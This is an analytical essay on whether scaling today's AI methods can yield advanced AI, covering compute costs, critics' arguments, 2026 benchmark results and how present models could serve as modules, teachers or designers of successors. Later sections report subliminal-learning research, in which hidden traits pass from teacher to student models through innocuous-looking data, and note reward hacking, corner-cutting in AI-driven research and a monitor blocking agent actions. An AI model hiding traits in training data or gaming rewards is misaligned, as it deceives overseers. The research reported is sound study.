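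The 10,000 figure is rough. RL gained about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so gaining 60 points would take 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,000 times the compute. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the charts contain few points, and that a better RL algorithm can more than double the slope. These seem good reasons to doubt the exact ratio, but not the finding that steady gains on both lines require exponentially more compute.

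Epoch AI agrees that RL gains come largely with longer outputs, but doubts that the cost will persist. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December another model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the price of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

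Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that part of the rise in cost comes from models taking on larger tasks. A task that takes a person a week will use more compute than one that takes an hour, but the model may still be cheaper than the person.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly talking about different prices. Prices have fallen for abilities that some model already has, while Ord is concerned about the next ability, which may be expensive when it first appears. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found both effects in *The Price of Progress*: the price of a given benchmark score fell very quickly, but much of the progress in the highest scores came from more expensive models. So high prices are more likely to delay the wide use of a new ability than to prevent developers from reaching it.

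A shortage of chips could still interrupt the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. It predicted that frontier models would become more expensive as a result, and that everyday users would move to smaller ones.

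## The argument that present methods lack something essential

Several prominent researchers think more compute, data and money can't supply what today's models lack. Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" many people read as an argument for scaling, expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large language models (LLMs). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who left Meta to co-found the start-up AMI Labs, considers LLMs a detour. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Jerry Tworek, who championed reinforcement learning at OpenAI, both think something fundamental is missing. So does Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning.

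Critics point to gaps in learning during use, learning from few examples, modelling how the world works, and staying reliable over long tasks. If scaling can't close one of these gaps, the strong version of the claim, that scaling today's methods is enough, fails. The weak version, that these methods will be part of advanced AI, fails only if closing the gap would mean giving them up altogether, which is much harder to show.

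LeCun, Sutskever and Tworek have founded companies that look for alternatives to present methods, while Altman and Amodei run companies that depend on scaling. Because all five have a stake in the answer, their arguments deserve more weight than their confidence.

### Continual learning

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so during use it can only learn by keeping information in its context, the text it is working with. This kind of learning is flexible enough that a model can pick up the rules of a new game or the conventions of a codebase and apply them in the same session.

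Tworek used to believe that large-scale RL was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini models. Their case appears in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with them. Tworek points out that coding tools have to compress their context after a while, and he doesn't count remembering the last few dozen minutes as long-term learning. On this view, a model that fails at a new kind of problem doesn't learn from it on its own, because people at the laboratory collect examples and retrain it.

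The obvious alternative is to keep updating the parameters during use, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old abilities as it gains new ones. The gradient descent formula shows why. Training on a new task moves the parameters by −η∇L_new, which changes the error on an old task by roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

When the two sets of slopes point in opposing directions, the product on the right is negative, and the old error rises as the new one falls. Pretraining mostly avoids this problem because it mixes examples from many subjects. A model that learned from one user's work would instead see a long run of similar examples, with no others mixed in to keep the old error from rising.

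Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022, mainly with image classifiers, that larger pretrained networks forget less. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training data or store notes outside the network. Tworek is right that none of this yet amounts to a simple and dependable method.

In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued more generally that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and no training set contains those details. Sutton wants an agent that learns continually from its own actions, observations and rewards, which would make a separate training phase unnecessary.

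Patel asked why an LLM couldn't serve as the starting point for such an agent. Sutton replied that knowledge needs a goal or an outcome to check it against, and an LLM has neither in ordinary conversation. He added that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily bad but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become locked into that approach. AlphaGo Zero fits this pattern because it outplayed a predecessor that had learned from human games. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. An agent that began an office job with random actions would learn very little before its employer stopped using it.

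The big-world argument gives good reason to think that advanced AI systems will have to learn during use, but it doesn't show that gradient descent is unsuitable for this. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already do a little gradient descent as they process input. Apart from the fading, their update to the table S is exactly one gradient step on the error ½‖v − Sᵀk‖², with step size β. The table is small and belongs to a single session, so this is far from what Sutton wants, but it is a limited form of learning in a model whose weights are frozen.

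Tworek and Anil themselves think the next architecture need not discard the transformer altogether. Their view is fairly close to that of Genewein and colleagues, who class continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm. Continual learning would still be a big change for safety research, because the parameters tested before release would change afterwards.

### Learning from few examples

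Sutskever considers poor generalisation the more fundamental problem. In November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining but would not make the mistakes that models make. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career.

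The pretraining law gives some support to the view that larger models alone won't close this gap. A child hears something like 100 million words before adolescence, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2024 constants, Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty 0.075. An unlimited model would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same total error with a data penalty of 0.156. That would reduce the tokens it needs by a factor of

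(0.156 / 0.075)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.4

It would still need about 190 billion tokens, nearly 2,000 times the number of words the child hears. This estimate extends the formula far beyond the models researchers fitted it to, and a child also learns from seeing, touching and getting answers. But the gap is so large that, even with these caveats, size alone probably isn't enough. Sutskever is looking for a better learning algorithm, which would change the formula's constants.

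Driving is the usual example of the difference. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its author needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven over 100,000 times as far. The comparison is unfair, though, because Waymo drives most of those miles to carry passengers, whether or not its system still needs the practice, and because a teenager starts with many years of experience in seeing and moving.

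Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn skills like these so quickly. His best argument is that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, so if people learn even these quickly and reliably, they may simply have better machine learning. This is plausible but not conclusive, since evolution could have given people general abilities that also help with mathematics. He also mentions that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case a better algorithm might not be enough.

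Sutton blames the training method itself: "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well." He argues that if many solutions fit the training data, nothing in the algorithm favours the ones that also work on new data. This is too strong as a general statement. If a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and in its only training example both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2, the parameter values (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) always changes both parameters equally, so it ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest parameters.

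Gradient descent is more likely to find some solutions than others, and the dispute is over whether it tends to find good ones. Patel pointed to LLMs' progress from simple sums to Olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that nobody knows exactly what information an LLM has already received, so nobody can tell how much of its success is generalisation. That is a fair objection to many test results, but the same uncertainty prevents him from showing that the models generalise badly.

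There is also a practical reply, which Sutton partly supplies himself. Every child has to learn from scratch, but developers can train one AI system and copy it. If the cost of training is spread over a million copies, it matters much less that the system needed far more data than a person would. The inefficiency remains a serious problem where data is scarce, as it may be for a new area of science or the working habits of one small company.

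### World models

Given a situation s and an action a, a world model F predicts the next situation:

s′ = F(s, a)

A system can then plan by running several possible actions through F, comparing the predicted results and choosing the best. LeCun thinks that LLMs lack this ability and that training on text can't provide it. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said the industry has invested hundreds of billions on the assumption that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, an assumption he called "complete BS". In an earlier, slightly more careful statement quoted in Fortune (2025), he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..."

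LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). In simplified form, with an action included, it minimises this error:

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

x is what the system observes now, and y is what it observes next. E turns an observation into an abstract description, and P predicts the next description. Because the error compares descriptions and not pixels, the system can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how the leaves on a tree will move. E and P are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. According to Transformer, a robot using a version called V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before, but planning with such models is so far limited to fairly short and specific tasks.

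Sutton's version of the objection is that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen. This isn't quite right about pretraining, because the training text includes many records of actions followed by results, such as commands followed by the computer's output, and the model has to predict both. His description fits the RL stage better. When developers train a model to use tools, they usually exclude the tools' output from the training loss, so the model learns which commands to issue but isn't directly trained to predict the results.

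Experiments on small transformers support both sides. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained one to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network had never seen a board, yet the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they edited that activity, its predicted moves changed to match the altered position. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. The best one gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours. Predicting sequences can therefore produce a world model, but good predictions under normal conditions don't guarantee a coherent one.

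LeCun's most concrete evidence comes from the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports him saying that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video from industrial sensors. He also points to the lack of household robots and level-five cars, which would drive anywhere in any conditions without a human. These failures are real, but they may have more to do with the data than the method. Google DeepMind and others are already training large generative models to simulate environments. An advanced AI system, as defined here, also has to do intellectual work, which doesn't require the ability to do household chores.

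Genewein and colleagues also expect human-level AGI to need robust world models, but they say these could come from either "integration" or "reliable emergence". If world models emerge from more of the same training, scale can close this gap.

### Reliability over long tasks

LeCun has argued for years that small errors accumulate when a model writes one token after another. If each step has a chance e of going fatally wrong, the chance of completing n steps is

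(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that a step goes fatally wrong, is 0.1%, a model completes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, but 10,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. The weak point is the assumption that errors are fatal, because a model that reasons at length can notice a mistake, go back and try another approach. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, e falls to 0.01%, and it completes 10,000 steps about 37% of the time. Success on long tasks therefore depends on how well a model corrects itself, and the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on their length.

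Some models do very well on tests but fail in ordinary use. Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug and having it introduce another, then bring back the first when the user complains. He suggests two explanations: that RL may make models too narrowly focused, and that developers inadvertently design training tasks to resemble the tests on which they want to look good. Tworek makes a similar point, calling training tasks and standard evaluations two sides of the same coin.

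RL also gives a weak signal on long tasks. In GRPO, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so the model learns nothing until the attempt is finished, and even then the signal doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. Sutskever expects developers to fix this with a value function, which estimates during the attempt how well it is going. PPO already had a second network that did much the same job, which GRPO removed. Sutskever also says that developers could get the same results without a value function, but more slowly.

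Anil adds that a transformer has a fixed depth. Information passes through a few dozen to about a hundred layers before the model produces its next token. Writing out intermediate reasoning gets around this, because each extra token allows another pass through the layers, but Anil considers it an inefficient workaround. Like Sutskever, he is criticizing the models' efficiency, which doesn't imply a limit on what they can eventually do.

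In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI* (2025), Marcus lists reasoning, hallucinations, "stupid errors" and factuality as unsolved problems, and says deep learning "has hit a wall on these issues", at least until someone invents a new technique.

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success rate:

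p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put h at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three years later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

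A 90-fold increase in the time horizon is hard to reconcile with the claim that progress has hit a wall. But the horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time, which isn't reliable performance. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person four hours, and reaches 99% only on tasks that take about ten minutes. METR also warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they resemble the problems that RL trains on.

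Genewein and colleagues cite a more striking example of a long task, in which AI ported Bun, a program with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But a port is unusually well specified, because the new program should do what the old one does. Even Altman thinks LLMs "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need a lot of judgement, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. Neither METR's tasks nor the port is much evidence of how well AI can do that kind of work.

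### Altman's bet on another architecture

In early 2026 Altman told students that he bets there is another architecture to find that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", according to Dubach's transcription in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Marcus quotes almost the same words in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and treats them as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

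The context makes this reading doubtful. According to a reader's comment on Marcus's blog, someone had asked Altman which area of AI was as undervalued as OpenAI had been in 2016. He named the search for a new architecture and added that models were finally smart enough to help with it, but he didn't say that AGI would require a new architecture. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that in February he had told Stanford students that anyone then in their second year would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". A few months later he called betting against the scaling of LLMs "quite misguided".

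A gain of that size would still be enormous. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, from an uncertain extrapolation, that replacing LSTMs with transformers cut the compute needed for a large 2023 training run by a factor of about 350. The switch left backpropagation, pretraining and most of the RL toolkit in place, so even a discovery on this scale would be compatible with the weak version of the claim.

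Dubach argues that the transformer's worst faults are structural, citing a proof that the compute attention needs must grow with the square of the text's length. But the proof depends on a conjecture about the difficulty of certain computations, and it applies only to attention. In three-quarters of its layers, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already replaces attention with a mechanism that needs less compute.

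### What other researchers expect

The most widely quoted survey on the question comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from people in academia. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as showing that most academics in the field side with LeCun.

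The figure is useful evidence of what researchers thought before the results of 2026, but the question's wording is vague. Someone who took "current approaches" to mean bigger pretrained transformers could answer "very unlikely" and still expect that adding RL, tools and some form of memory would be enough. The question also covered only the strong claim that current approaches are enough on their own, so a respondent who agreed with Hassabis that AGI needs large foundation models plus one or two breakthroughs would have counted as a sceptic.

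Genewein and colleagues described a similar "relatively broad consensus" in 2026. They cite no survey for it, and they expect some of the missing parts to be evolutions of the current paradigm. Most experts could therefore both doubt that scaling is enough and expect today's methods to survive.

### The benchmark results of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is the benchmark most relevant to the critics' claims. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of them. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people, not just on how many games the player completes. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness (the software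 that connects a model to the games), according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models. But the parameters were frozen in both cases, so better handling of the model's working memory was apparently enough to add 37 points and make up nearly all of the shortfall, at least in short games.

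After this result, it would be hard to argue that present models can't learn unfamiliar rules from interaction. Genewein and colleagues had written, citing studies from 2025, that models still struggled to make robust decisions in interactive environments. That judgement now looks partly out of date. The result is weaker evidence about whether models can learn over months. Developers may also have trained on similar games of their own, which would be an example of what Sutskever and Tworek complain about. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

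Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, or 42 of 43 problems, and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 score was on the 50 original problems, while Astra took a corrected set from June 2026, after Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections could account for part of the rise, but surely not most of it.

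Sutton would not think the FrontierMath results refute his view. He told Patel that mathematics is closer to planning, where a system works out the consequences of given assumptions, and that a system has to learn about the empirical world from experience. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against Marcus's claim about reasoning than against Sutton's claim about experience.

### Which sceptical predictions have failed

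The clearest failed prediction is one of LeCun's. In a January 2022 interview, he said that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this and even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could say what happens to the object. Also in 2022, Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It was wrong as a forecast about progress in general. He later listed specific walls, and most of the first, reasoning, has since been overcome. Errors and hallucinations still occur, though less often than before.

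Other criticisms have held up. The open models of 2026 still keep their parameters fixed during use, and they need thousands of times as much text as a person does. LeCun's remark about household robots and level-five cars was still true in the summer of 2026. Progress on benchmarks has not removed any of these limitations, and they are the best reasons to doubt the strong version of the claim.

Many of the best-known statements were never really testable. LeCun's prediction about "just" scaling LLMs has no clear test, because developers have long since added RL, tools and search. If one of their systems reached human level, he could say they hadn't just scaled an LLM. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. He told Patel that he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them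 freely, so nobody can check whether a new model has it. Marcus is right, on most definitions, that scaling has not led to AGI, but his claim has no deadline.

The optimists' record isn't obviously better. Tworek's guess of AGI in 2025 was wrong, and he came to doubt that RL was enough because lab progress didn't fully carry over into reliable real-world ability. Altman's forecast at Stanford has a date, since those second-year students should graduate in 2028, but people will probably still disagree then about what counts as AGI.

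## How present methods could be reused in systems of another design

Even if the critics are right that scaling today's methods can't produce advanced AI systems, those methods could still contribute to systems of another design. They could supply one module, be combined with a search procedure or proof checker, or be used to train or design the new system.

A present model used as a module or partner would be part of the new system, which would make the weak version of the claim true. If the model served only as a teacher or designer, it might not be part of its successor, and the weak version could be false. Some findings about present models might still matter in that case, because those models taught the successor or wrote its code.

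### A module: V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 is a version of JEPA, LeCun's alternative to LLMs, and he is among the researchers who built it at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from over a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions:

1. The training program cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
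2. An encoder, E, turns the visible patches, x, into an abstract description made of numbers.
3. A predictor, P, receives this description along with markers, m, that show where the hidden patches were. It predicts the descriptions of those patches.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, Ē, processes the complete clip, y, and supplies the correct descriptions.
5. Gradient descent adjusts E and P to reduce the difference on the hidden patches:

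‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

The slow copy, Ē, prevents a trivial solution. If gradient descent could adjust both sides of the comparison, E could end up giving every clip the same description, and the predictions would be perfect but useless. So gradient descent does not update Ē, whose parameters are instead a running average of E's.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video. This predictor takes the current frame, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the description of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The videos had no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded.

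To use the arm, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The program samples 800 possible actions, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each predicted description is from the description of the goal. It then samples again around the actions that came closest. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and the program starts over. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan.

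Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, running each task ten times in each. The arm always reached a target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%. But a person had to supply pictures of two intermediate steps for the cup and box tasks, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Predictions also became less accurate the further ahead they went, so JEPA has a problem similar to the accumulating errors that LeCun criticises in LLMs.

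V-JEPA 2 is new mainly in its training objective, which the survey *World Models* (2026) describes as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. The rest of the system is mostly familiar. Its encoder and both predictors are transformers trained by gradient descent, with a long pretraining stage followed by a short specialised one. It also improves with scale. Increasing its size from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.5 percentage points, and increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos added another point.

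The researchers also connected the encoder to an LLM, and the combination outperformed other models of about 8 billion parameters on several tests of answering questions about videos. So JEPA and LLMs can be modules of the same system. According to Transformer, LeCun's full plan also includes a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons to new situations. V-JEPA 2 doesn't learn from the consequences of the robot's actions, because its parameters stay the same however those actions turn out.

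If advanced AI systems were built along these lines, many techniques for examining a transformer's internals would probably still work on the modules. Findings about behaviors that LLMs learn from human text would not apply to a network trained only on video. The goal would also be in a different place. In the robot, the goal is a picture chosen by a person, and the system searches for actions whose predicted description matches it. An action that produced a matching description without achieving the goal would closely resemble reward hacking.

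### A partner: AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a transformer with a search procedure and Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues modelled it on AlphaZero (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

A person or program builds a Lean proof by issuing commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows the goals that remain to be proved. AlphaProof's network takes these remaining goals as input, proposes several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search algorithm tries the most promising tactics, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.

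Each tactic costs one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proving, only the longest branch counts. If one part takes three more steps and the other five, the score from there is

G = min(−3, −5) = −5

and not −8. This encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

Training had four stages:

1. The network, with 3 billion parameters, learned next-token prediction on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
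2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the successful attempts, which made the next round of search more effective.

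A faulty translation is still usable in the fourth stage, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove whatever the statement actually means. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

For the hardest problems there is a further step, test-time RL. AlphaProof generates a large number of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. Hubert and colleagues report these results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), without geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

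| Average compute per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of test-time RL | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of test-time RL | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO problems, the first 360-fold increase in compute added 10.5 points, and a further 1,000-fold increase added 14.6. More search keeps helping, but the compute required grows quickly.

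At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the new problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five that did not involve geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of test-time RL. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof is no longer at the frontier. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that have since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them formalised in Lean. Lean has stayed useful as a proof checker while the systems that write the proofs have changed.

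Another component of a system can make up for a known weakness of the neural network. Language models often write plausible arguments that are wrong, but a finished AlphaProof proof can't contain one, because Lean would reject it. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A system rewarded for proofs could benefit from a mistranslation that makes a problem easy, so research on reward hacking would still apply. Test-time RL also changes the network's parameters, so the network that finds the proof is different from the one researchers could have examined beforehand.

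### A teacher: subliminal learning

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the outputs of an older one, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can work between very different designs because it requires only the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, trains its final model to match the token probabilities of several specialist models. Distillation is meant to pass on skills, but it may also pass on other traits.

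In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed, in *Subliminal Learning*, that this can happen even when the training data looks unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
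4. A student that starts from the same base model, without the instruction, learns from the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often answers the test question with the teacher's preferred animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student of a teacher that prefers owls also mentions owls in answers to everyday questions.

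Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. Suppose teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀, and the teacher's preference comes from a small change, d, so that its parameters are θ₀ + d. For any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jd, where J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

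s ≈ ηJᵀJd

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is d · s ≈ η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, including number sequences, never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. The argument fails if the student and teacher have different starting points, because d then no longer describes the difference between them. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points.

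In later experiments, a shared starting point made the effect much stronger but wasn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with small language models and compared each student with controls whose teachers had no such preference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both initial parameters and training data order, this happened in only 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, model families with different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

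Part of the preference was in how often the teacher used certain numbers. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no other pattern, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5–36% remained in OLMo.

The shared starting point mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, as in DeepSeek-AI's method. Students built from other models also acquired the preference, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. This result is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include the probabilities of animal names. Removing these names from the comparison between teacher and student sharply reduced the effect but didn't always eliminate it.

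Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In one of their experiments, a model's rate of answering "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when they left out the standard instruction that had been present during training. The effect also vanished when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so calling it an artefact of LoRA seems too strong. Its sensitivity to context is still a good reason not to expect it everywhere.

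A system with a truly new architecture couldn't start from a transformer's parameters. If it learned only from a transformer's text, hidden traits would probably transfer weakly, if at all, but they might transfer more easily if it learned from the transformer's full output probabilities. Nobody can be confident about this yet, because Pythia and OLMo are both transformers and the experiments mostly concern harmless preferences. A student trained to imitate its teacher will still pick up much of the teacher's visible behavior, even if their architectures differ.

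### A designer: AI doing AI research

Present models could also do the research that leads to their replacement. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" if it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and "collaborates" if it does large parts of the work under close direction.

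By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February, and it led or collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic cautions that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

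The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If AI did a share s of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is only 1.35 for s = 0.26. A larger speed-up would have to come from the work on which Claude collaborates, or from something other than AI.

METR has examined Anthropic's evidence twice. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, which relied partly on a survey of staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

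For its second review, in November, METR had access to internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is the best outside evidence so far that the designer route is already in use.

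It leaves a lot of room for doubt, however. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also concedes that public models alone could support the view that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump. The case for acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

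AI research by AI could prolong the current paradigm, because each improvement to present methods raises the standard that a rival has to beat. Present models do best when a task is well specified and a program can score the result, as in much of the work of tuning an optimiser or speeding up code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 15 months models went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark to reproducing nearly all of them, though reproducing a paper is still far from having a new idea. Genewein and colleagues think models are plausibly already helping to create better training data for their successors.

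The same skills could also help new methods replace today's sooner. New methods often lose to established ones because they lack well-chosen settings or efficient code. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a company with that many could assign some to test hundreds of neglected ideas with better settings and code. But agents can't remove the need for large experiments, since some advantages appear only at scale.

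The first effect is probably stronger for now, because the evidence of acceleration mostly concerns well-specified work on existing methods. That could change once models are good at choosing which unproven ideas to test in large experiments.

Findings about how present models behave while doing research would matter whether or not their successors share their design. A model that cuts corners when designing a system could leave a flaw in it, whatever the architecture. According to Raj, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or over 20,000. A blocked action isn't necessarily harmful.

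### Which findings would carry over

Findings about a present method can concern its training objective (for example, that imperfect rewards lead to reward hacking), its internal structure (where a network stores a piece of information) or its behaviour (how a model responds to a certain request). How many of them would still apply depends on the route:

| Route | Training objective | Internal structure | Behaviour |
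|---|---|---|---|
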